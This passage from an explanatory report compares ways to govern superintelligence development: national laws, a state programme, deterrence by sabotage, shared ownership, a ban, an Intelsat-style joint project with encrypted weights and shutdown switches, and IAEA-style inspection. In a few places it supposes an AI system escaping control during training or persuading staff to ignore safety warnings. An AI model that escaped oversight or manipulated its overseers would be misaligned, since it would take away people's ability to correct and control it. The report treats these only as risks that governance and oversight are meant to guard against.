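Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

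An auditor hired by a company can find problems the company's own staff missed. But the company can limit what the auditor examines, as OpenAI did with the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, and can ignore the findings without legal penalty.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | What it can require | Effect on a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Information, access for evaluation, restriction or withdrawal of a model | Applies if the developer offers models in the EU |
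| California's frontier AI law | The state's attorney general | A published safety framework and incident reports | Hard to enforce against a company with no presence in the state |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | A licence to sell advanced chips | Limits the developer's chips but not its conduct |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing | None, unless the developer signs |

National laws protect people outside the developer's country most effectively when those people make up a large market. The EU can make demands of an American company because the company wants to sell to some 450 million Europeans. Australia, whose government waited weeks to hear about the Medicare breach, has far less market access to withhold, and most countries have less than Australia.

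The AI Act also eases competition a little, since it binds every developer that sells in Europe to the same rules. But it would not hold back a company that expected a decisive strategic advantage, because that advantage would be worth far more than a year or two of European sales. If the United States, the EU and Japan passed matching laws that covered training as well as sales, few companies could realistically avoid them all. However, those governments would have to agree on standards and accept one another's inspections, which is already a limited form of international oversight.

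None of these laws does much to restrict who controls a superintelligence. A government that can inspect and license a company can also take it over, and an American statute would not protect foreigners from the American government.

### A programme run by one state

A government could build superintelligence itself, or direct the companies that do, instead of regulating them. The first recommendation that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress in November 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The commission called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI.

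*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined what such a programme would need. After interviewing specialists in intelligence, special operations and data centres, they concluded that American laboratories could not keep their secrets from China, and that a cheap attack could disable a very expensive data centre for months. They wanted vetted staff, hardened sites and safer supply chains, and worried about how to stop a few people from controlling the result.

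The main difficulty with a secret national programme is that precautions against spies also keep out people who might notice a mistake. Many researchers in American laboratories come from abroad and might fail the security vetting, and outside scientists could not check a secret safety case. Everyone who judged the risk would work for the project, as happened at Los Alamos when scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Better security would still be valuable, since a stolen model could end up with someone who took no precautions, but a government can require private companies to improve their security without taking them over.

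A national programme would end the rivalry between companies in one country and might lengthen that country's lead. It would not change the risk to outsiders, because the government would still keep much of the benefit and bear only a small part of the harm. It would also worsen the problem of control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that 95.8% of the world's people live outside the United States and would have no ownership of an American project or influence over it. Even Americans might have little of either. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice-president.

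### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also reject an American Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think China would notice such a large effort and would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it. They expect the great powers to deter one another instead through the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals could start with covert interference in training runs and move on to open cyberattacks and, in the end, missiles aimed at data centres.

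The scheme requires no treaty and very little trust, and it would work against both a race between states and domination by one of them. Its main weakness is that a rival has to judge how close a project is to success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance by the other side would cost a state 100, that sabotage would cost it 20 in retaliation and risk of war, and that sabotage works half the time. If the state thinks the project has a probability q of leading to dominance, an attack pays when

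0.5 × q × 100 > 20, that is, when q > 40%.

If a rival would act against a project only once it put the chance of success above 40%, a project that looks 30% likely to succeed can carry on undisturbed. If an intelligence explosion then raises the true chance to 90% within a month, the rival may find out too late. A false rumour could also push the rival's estimate above 40% and start a needless conflict. Nuclear deterrence is less sensitive to such errors, because a government threatens to retaliate after an attack and does not need to predict one. Progress in AI software is hard to see from outside, and a developer can spread its training over several sites.

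Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest more transparency, including AI-assisted inspections, to make the threat more stable. In the example, reliable inspectors would bring the rival's estimate closer to the truth. But the scheme would then need verification and lose much of its advantage over a treaty.

Deterrence also leaves out most of the people at risk. Only a few states could sabotage a well-defended data centre, and they would act to protect themselves from domination. If the United States and China both let slow, careless projects continue because neither seemed likely to win outright, a country such as Brazil would have no way to object.

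### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom's open global investment model keeps development in private companies but encourages people, funds and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host country, presumably the United States, could still regulate the companies and stop them from developing more advanced AI, but it would promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes on them or make foreign shareholders sell. Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this arrangement, since Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded. He says it might persuade people to resist nationalisation, which is one reason to consider it.

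He gives three reasons for it. The first is that property law is older and better tested than any new institution people might create for AGI. The second is that wide ownership would spread the gains and the influence. Powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to stop a government from seizing the company, and a rival country could buy part of the winner instead of trying to beat it. The third is that the model could realistically be adopted, given what those now in power want and how little time may be left. He suggests a high limit, perhaps 20% of a company, on what any one country may own.

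A company can distribute its profits widely while a few shareholders hold much of the voting power. Bostrom gives an example in which Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a responsible-AI framework could hold the others, and founders might receive Class C. If a company issued 900 million Class A shares, 99 million Class B and 1 million Class C, the Class A holders would receive 90% of the profits and have 31% of the votes, while the Class C holders would receive 0.1% of the profits and have 35% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed, and stresses that his figures are only examples.

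He defends the model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. It would be 0.96 for an American project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, so selling shares would be slightly more equal than nationalisation.

By the same formula, a project owned equally by the citizens of several countries would have a coefficient of 1 minus their share of the world's population. It would do better than global shareholding if its members had more than about a tenth of the world's people, as the United States, the EU and Japan together do, with about 11%. Bostrom's objections to such projects are more about feasibility than fairness. He doubts that those who now hold power and money would agree to them, and expects them to be slow,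 expensive and hard to secure against spies.

Foreign shareholdings would reduce competition only modestly. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 keeps a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the rival owned a fifth of the leader's winnings, enmity would fall to 0.8 and the chance of disaster to 75%. The leader would reach full safety only if the rival owned four-fifths. Bostrom likewise writes that foreign shareholdings are not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own efforts, though they might make those efforts less urgent.

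Shareholders might not protect people who own no shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Charities and governments could hold shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would pay for services. These benefits depend on the generosity of others, and they don't give the poor a say in how much risk a company takes.

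Shareholders would also tend to vote for risk. In the earlier example, the world gains 1 from success and loses 9 from failure. If people benefit only through their shares, someone with an average stake gains on balance when the risk is below 10%. With ten times the average stake the limit is 53%, and with a hundred times it is 92%. Someone who owns no shares loses at any risk. Since votes go with shares, most votes would belong to people with high limits. The rich might be more careful than this if they gain little from additional wealth, as Bostrom argued in 2014. The poor would have a reason to accept some risk if cures reached everyone.

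One of Bostrom's suggestions would give other countries real power. To stop the host government from seizing a company, he proposes that several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres. The data centres would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut them down by withholding their messages. He intends this to protect investors, but the same countries could use it to halt a dangerous training run, which would be a crude form of international supervision. Bostrom says his model is compatible with international standards, monitoring and enforcement, so it is mainly an alternative to a joint project. A supervisor could oversee the companies whoever owned their shares.

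### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The second condition gives public consent more weight than any other proposal does, but the statement does not specify who would measure public support or decide whether scientists agreed.

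The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that even an international project should not try to build superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to the book, compares such a project to a group of alchemists who could not turn lead into gold, however well they cooperated, because none of them knew how. It argues that no one knows how to build superintelligence safely either, so even the best plan that international builders could agree on would fail.

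The supplement also doubts that the project's managers would refuse dangerous work. They might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades, while researchers promised them medical breakthroughs. The supplement cites two disasters from 1986. Operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test that had failed in three earlier years, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. The authors infer that three delays are about as many as people will tolerate, though they say they are less confident about institutions than about machine intelligence.

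Two disasters cannot establish such a limit. The James Webb Space Telescope launched safely in 2021 after more than a decade of repeated delays. The disasters do support the weaker claim that organisations whose job is to launch or test things find it hard to stop. A separate inspectorate would be under less pressure to continue than the managers of a joint project, because it would have no superintelligence of its own to finish. This is a reason to keep the programme's supervisors separate from its builders.

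The argument about knowledge depends on whether builders can learn safely as they go. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought who has developed plans for a joint project, criticised the book for relying on a sudden jump from systems people can control to one they cannot. If progress is more gradual, researchers can study the faults of weaker systems and use AI to help correct them before building stronger ones. A supervised project with no close rivals could slow down at the most dangerous stage. MIRI would answer that methods that work on a weak system may fail on the first one strong enough to escape, and that nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

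MacAskill's plan also offers member states a share of the project's benefits in return for ending their own programmes. A ban would offer them only safety. Everyone would forgo what superintelligence might do for medicine and growth, and the United States would give up its lead. But as long as it lasted, a ban would prevent anyone from losing control of a superintelligence or using one to rule the world, because none would exist.

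It is uncertain how long a ban could last, because the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which a single modern AI chip could perform in a couple of months. A ban would probably slow this trend by reducing research, especially if it covered research into more efficient training. Enforcing such a ban would require inspectors to watch scientists as well as data centres. Supervision based on a compute threshold would face the same problem, but a licensed project could try to stay ahead of secret builders.

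An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a secret builder would then cause a disaster nine times out of ten. Over 20 years the chance of a disaster is about 30%. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely in that time, waiting would be better than a supervised project with a 50% risk of disaster, but worse than one with a 10% risk. MIRI thinks the project's risk is close to 100% with present knowledge, so it prefers even an unreliable ban. Someone who thinks supervision could cut the risk to a few per cent would choose the project, unless they expected the ban to be almost perfect.

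*If Anyone Builds It* points out that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else, and a ban cannot be purely national. If only the United States banned development, developers elsewhere could continue, and American companies would have good reason to ask for the ban's repeal. States would need inspectors to check that others were complying. They would also need an authority they all accepted to decide when the conditions for lifting the ban had been met.

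## Joint laboratories and a satellite consortium as models

If states never banned superintelligence, or banned it and later lifted the ban, they could decide to build it together. People who propose a joint project often model it on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. William MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar prefer Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station are also useful comparisons, because their partners include rival powers.

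### Four joint projects

| | CERN | ITER | International Space Station | Intelsat (terms of 1964) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Treaty signed 1953, in force 1954 | Treaty signed 2006, in force 2007 | Treaty signed 1998 | Interim agreements signed 1964 |
| Members | 12 at first, now 25 | EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, US | US, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European states | 11 at first, over 140 by 2001 |
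| Who pays | Members, according to national income | EU about 45%, the others about 9% each, mostly in parts | Each partner pays for its own modules | Members, according to expected use |
| Who decides | One vote each, usually by simple majority | Unanimity on the largest questions, weighted votes on others if consensus fails | Consensus, with NASA usually deciding if that fails | Weighted votes, with a US majority |
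| Knowledge shared | Published for everyone | Members share the results | Mainly what partners need to fit the modules together | Members get all technical data free |
| Military value | Little | Little | Some, through rocket technology | Considerable |
| Who profits | Anyone who can use the discoveries | Nobody yet; members hope to build power stations | Partners keep rights to work done in their modules | Members, as investors |
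| Cost and delay | About CHF 1.23 billion a year; main collider about three years late | From about €5 billion to over €20 billion; start moved from 2016 to 2034 | From $8 billion to over $100 billion; completed in 2011, not the mid-1990s | COMSAT, the American partner, raised $200 million; global coverage in five years |

CERN began as an attempt to restore European science after the Second World War. The 12 states at its founding conference included West Germany, communist Yugoslavia and several countries that Germany had occupied less than a decade earlier (Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website). Slovenia became the 25th full member in June 2025 (GOV.SI, *Slovenia officially becomes 25th member of CERN*, 2025). Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* restricts CERN to pure science and closely related research, and forbids military work.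 CERN also has to make its results generally available, so a spy would find little secret research to steal.

Germany is paying 20.4% of CERN's budget in 2026 and Estonia 0.17%, according to the laboratory's scale of contributions. Germany therefore pays about 120 times as much for the same single vote. Members can accept this because no vote at CERN is likely to make one of them rich or powerful. When CERN released the software for the World Wide Web free of charge in 1993, American companies earned much of the money that followed, although the United States is not a member.

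ITER's members argued for about a year and a half over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan before choosing France. They planned to start the machine in 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. Much of the trouble comes from how the members contribute. Each wants its own industry to learn how to build a reactor, so they have divided even single components between them. Europe and South Korea, for example, each make sections of the chamber that will hold the hot fuel. Engineers found that some sections did not match closely enough to weld together, and the repairs added to the delay.

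The space station's partners made themselves dependent on one another without pooling their technology. For most of the station's life, Russian engines kept it in orbit and American solar panels supplied much of its electricity. Neither country could easily leave, and their crews went on working together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The partners never admitted China, and in 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from most direct cooperation with it. China has since built its own station.

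A joint AI project might try to make its members similarly dependent on one another, although a model is much easier to copy than a rocket engine. Like Intelsat, but unlike CERN and ITER, it would also have to settle who controls a product that is valuable as soon as it works.

### How Intelsat worked

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how communications satellites became an international project. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. In May he promised Congress a global satellite system as well as a landing on the Moon.

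The telephone company AT&T already planned to build its own system using satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Most of its traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The US government wanted to win those countries over and to avoid a private monopoly. It preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can work with simpler aerials. So the decision to make the system global also affected the choice of technology.

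In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public the rest. The US government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. This left a small group that could agree quickly. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states signed interim agreements in 1964. *国際電気通信衛星機構（ITSO）*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the number of founding countries at 11.

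Each country's vote depended on how much it would use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% as new members joined. COMSAT also managed the satellites. But important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support.

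On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Japan and Australia even if every European state objected. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The interim agreements required members to negotiate permanent ones, and members expected the American lead to be smaller by the time they did. The talks began in February 1969 and included many more countries. Delegates agreed a text in May 1971, and the permanent agreements came into force on 12 February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. They created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and moved the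 management of the satellites from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

Intelsat gradually lost its near-monopoly to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut its prices, and its rules against price discrimination required it to give poorer countries the same reductions. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to win friends through satellites. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the members decided in 2000 to split the organisation. They privatised the satellite business the following year and kept a small intergovernmental body to supervise the new company.

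### Why not CERN?

MacAskill and Hadshar think AGI will resemble communications satellites more than particle physics, because companies will sell it and people will use it for nearly everything. CERN's members pay for knowledge that anyone can use, whereas Intelsat's members expected a return on their investment. Intelsat also hired companies to build its satellites, and an AI project could similarly hire a laboratory that already has the staff and equipment.

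Intelsat's voting rules also make it an attractive model. The United States would be unlikely to join an AI project in which it had the same vote as Estonia, but its allies would gain little from a project in which they had no influence. Intelsat gave the Americans day-to-day control and their allies a say in the largest decisions. The 2025 paper does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, and it leaves open whether an international project is desirable at all.

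Bostrom expects joint government projects to be slow, expensive and legally untested, but he accepts that a CERN for AGI could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers. He also points out that neither a CERN nor an Intelsat would stop anyone from running a rival project unless states separately agreed to forbid it.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on military value. Armed forces used communications satellites, but they set up their own classified systems and left Intelsat to serve civilians, which made it easier for governments to share. But if armed forces ran separate AGI programmes, the most dangerous work would continue outside the joint project.

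### Who could pass or block a decision

In January 2026 MacAskill published a detailed plan, which Forethought calls "Intelsat for AGI". It would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

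He divides the project's equity as follows:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for countries in good standing, half of it split equally between countries and half according to population;
- 23% for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

To be in good standing, a country must not attack members and must get the project's permission before training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Members need this permission too, and must let the project check that a model will not learn to automate much of AI research. The joint project would therefore build AI while also licensing its possible competitors, and it would have an interest in refusing them.

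Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Suppose first that all equity carries votes. Shareholders other than the United States have 48%, so no major decision can pass against American wishes. The nine founders together have 67%, just above two-thirds. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, the United States and five of them would be enough founders but would have only about 61% of the votes, so they would need another 5% or so from other shareholders. The non-founders together have 33%, just too little to block a decision that all the founders support.

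Any four founders can block a major decision by refusing to support it, because the other five would be too few to pass it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do this together, although they might own only 7.5% of the project between them. The Five Eyes countries would need support from at least one of those four to pass a major decision. New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Germany's, although New Zealand has a much smaller population.

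These limits depend on details that the draft treaty does not settle. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. If shares without votes drop out of the total, the American share rises:

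| Which equity carries votes | Total voting equity | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 52% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90% | 58% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 67% | 78% | Yes |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes whenever no more than 78% of the equity could vote. This could happen at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%, or later if companies bought most of it. The requirement for six founders would still restrain the United States, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Read literally, the treaty could let the United States make every decision alone if voteless shares were not counted. MacAskill's summary of the plan gives the United States 52% of the votes and includes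 the requirement for founders, so the draft probably contains a mistake. A real treaty would need to state both rules.

Which decisions count as major is just as important. MacAskill's list includes which company to hire, what values and loyalties the AI may have, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but it does not mention starting a training run. Members would adopt a safety policy for development by a two-thirds vote, but within that policy the United States might be able to start the run that produced superintelligence with a simple majority. If the system escaped during training, the other members' veto over deployment would be useless.

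Forethought deliberately proposes a limited role for allies, arguing that the project could get most of the benefits of international control by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. MacAskill has become less sure about the whole idea. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he explains that he now thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion may be relatively mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives may lead developers to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals.

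### Divided weights and shutdown switches

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so the other founders would need some protection if an American government decided to ignore the treaty and take over the AGI. MacAskill proposes encrypting the model's weights and giving each founder a part, so that at least six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method for dividing a secret such as an encryption key. In its simplest form, the key is the point where a straight line crosses a vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key, but one person learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves need more points, and a curve that takes six points to identify would suit MacAskill's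 rule.

Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Soldiers who seized a data centre might therefore find a decrypted copy. Chips that decrypted weights only internally would make theft harder, but the other founders would have to trust whoever designed and installed the chips.

MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to switches that can shut down the data centres. If any founder could use them alone, the United States could not easily keep the system for itself, but any of nine governments could stop the project by mistake or to extort the others. If each founder had an independent 5% chance a year of shutting it down for a bad reason, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 37%. If four founders had to act together, the chance of a bad shutdown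 would be below 0.1%. Bostrom's system of signed messages would require several countries to act together.

MacAskill suspects the United States would reject universal switches. His weaker alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The United States would then keep its own chips even if all eight partners destroyed theirs. That might slow a takeover of the project but would not prevent one.

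Shared switches also conflict with good security. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which considers a hypothetical project run by the US government, recommends cutting the main data centres off from outside networks. That would rule out a remote shutdown device, so the president would have to send an order to a designated person inside the project. An international project could station a delegate from each founder at every data centre, with authority to halt the work. But a delegate in Texas would have little protection if the US government decided to remove her.

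### Stopping the work from inside

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately if they suspected extreme danger. The staff member would tell a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so that it could not persuade them to ignore a warning. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the project's board. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop work.

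She also proposes checkpoints before training, after the first stage of training, before staff use the model internally, and before they give it access to new systems or data. At each one, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The board would consist of technical experts and have binding powers granted by Congress, but it would have no authority over how the government used the AI.

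Similar checkpoints would fill the gap in MacAskill's list of major decisions by requiring broad agreement before the project trained a model. His governors represent countries that have invested in the project, and they would often lack the expertise to judge a safety case. An international project could have both governors and a body of experts nominated by the founders. The experts could decide whether a step was safe enough, and the governors could still reject it for political reasons.

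Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems far more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses. A project that followed her rules honestly might have to stop for years. She therefore recommends that the government prepare from the start for the possibility of giving up the race to AGI.

Staff could also dispute a decision through a formal channel, and remain anonymous by having someone else argue their case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure for employees who disagree on technical matters. Such a channel might be even more useful in an international project, where an engineer could fear trouble with her own government as well as her manager.

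### Slow decisions

A joint project might be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Intelsat achieved global coverage eight years after Kennedy's promise. The space station's first module launched 14 years after President Reagan announced the project in 1984. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev backed international fusion research in 1985, and on the current schedule ITER will start operating nearly half a century later.

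International management only partly explains these problems. Fusion is extremely difficult, the loss of two American space shuttles delayed the station, and national projects can also be late. Still, ITER and Intelsat suggest that a joint AI project should not guarantee each member a share of the work. ITER's members divide the work so that each receives its share, while Intelsat gave contracts in proportion to investment only if the price and quality were competitive. A project that gave nine countries a piece of the same model to train would probably repeat ITER's problems.

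MacAskill avoids this by hiring one or a few companies. But his plan would still need more money than any joint project has raised. He wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues. That seems very high for a single run, and may include the cost of new data centres. For every trillion dollars the project spent, the eight smaller founders would have to provide $150 billion, roughly a hundred times what all of CERN's members pay in a year. Parliaments might not approve such a sum in time for the project to use it.

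Slow decision-making can be useful if the project has to wait while its founders disagree. This happens when six founders have to approve a step, but if they have to approve a pause instead, the project continues until they agree. Under MacAskill's plan, four founders could delay deployment, which seems right, but they could not block a risky training run by voting. A slow joint project also does not protect anyone if a faster developer outside it ignores the ban.

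### More places for secrets to leak

Every extra government adds officials, engineers and computer systems that a spy could target. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, and an AI project that did the same would give its own members the means to build a rival. Bostrom also worries that staff from many countries might have diplomatic protection, which would make espionage harder to investigate. CERN can accept scientists from almost anywhere because it intends to publish what they find.

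The Manhattan Project illustrates the danger. Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British scientific mission and passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which closely copied the design for its first nuclear test in 1949. Excluding foreigners would have stopped Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos who also gave the Soviet Union information.

MacAskill and Hadshar would limit full technical access to a small group of founders, and they prefer countries that already share secrets. But four of the nine founders are not in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the project would have to give them full access or deny some of its owners what they need to know to cast an informed vote. Encrypted shares of the weights would help protect the models, but they would not stop a researcher from remembering how the project trained them.

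A country that receives a share of the benefits has less reason to steal the technology. An all-American project would be easier to guard than one with nine founders, but more governments might want to break into it. Intelsat offers little evidence about which effect is larger, because the Soviet Union could already build its own communications satellites.

### Commercial rivals

The United States could offer to share satellites in 1964 because no company was yet selling a global service. AT&T, the strongest potential competitor, bought more than a quarter of COMSAT's shares. Governments also controlled every rocket that could launch a satellite. By contrast, private companies now own nearly all advanced AI chips, and an AI project would have to deal with several companies that already sell frontier models and own most of the computing power.

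MacAskill would offer these companies equity and a chance to win the development contract. If the project hired only Anthropic, however, OpenAI and Google would have to stop their most advanced training or ask the project for permission. Hiring all of them would reduce their objections, but companies that expected to compete again in a few years would still want to keep their best methods from one another.

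Intelsat's monopoly did not last, even with American backing. France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, and the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. That dispute helped persuade European governments to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. Countries outside an AI project might similarly respond to a ban on chips by learning to make them. Competition with Intelsat made phone calls cheaper, but competition to build superintelligence could restart the race that the joint project was supposed to end.

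### The people outside

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill acknowledges that this arrangement is unjust to everyone else, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He expects the United States would not accept less influence than his plan gives it.

If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, India would receive about 1% of the equity under his formula. The United States, with less than a quarter of India's population, would own 52%. India would get its shares free, while the United States would have paid for its stake. But free shares might not carry a vote, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board.

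Intelsat also began with a narrow membership, then admitted more than a hundred countries on better terms. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's partners could expect a better deal later because they thought the American lead would shrink. An intelligence explosion might increase that lead, leaving the United States with less reason to give up its majority.

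A joint project would only partly close the gap between the risk that is rational for its builders and the risk that is rational for the world. Suppose again that success is worth 1 to the world and failure is a loss of 9, and that benefits are shared in proportion to ownership. A purely American project that kept all the gains would be worthwhile for Americans at any risk of failure below about 73%. The nine founders of a joint project, who would own 67% of it and bear about 9% of the loss, would together gain at any risk below about 45%. For the world as a whole the limit is still 10%, so people outside the project would want inspectors who did not answer only to its owners.

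## Inspection and enforcement

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for inspectors independent of a programme's owners, and OpenAI's leaders cited it in 2023. The agency has inspected nuclear plants since the early 1960s, often in countries that distrust one another, so there is plenty of evidence about what such a body can discover and how it can respond.

### How nuclear inspection works

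The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets its inspection rights from agreements with individual states. Countries that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These checks are meant to detect any diversion of material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

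Such a state has to tell the agency how each plant is designed, report how much nuclear material it holds, and let inspectors check both. To check the material, inspectors start with the amount a plant held at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. They use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits.

The IAEA concentrates on losses of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the official values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in anything less enriched. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2026) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, because a state might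 need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

Critics think these amounts are too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Measurement error can also hide missing material. If a large plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error.

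In one year, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent more than 14,000 days in the field and checked over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Many states have accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other places at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. Inspectors made 183 of these visits in 2018 (World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*). If a state has not accepted the protocol, the agency can vouch only for the material the state has declared.

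Short-notice visits can be effective because uranium leaves traces. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA took samples at three places that Iran had never declared and found man-made uranium particles at all of them.

If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot force its way into a building, and only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

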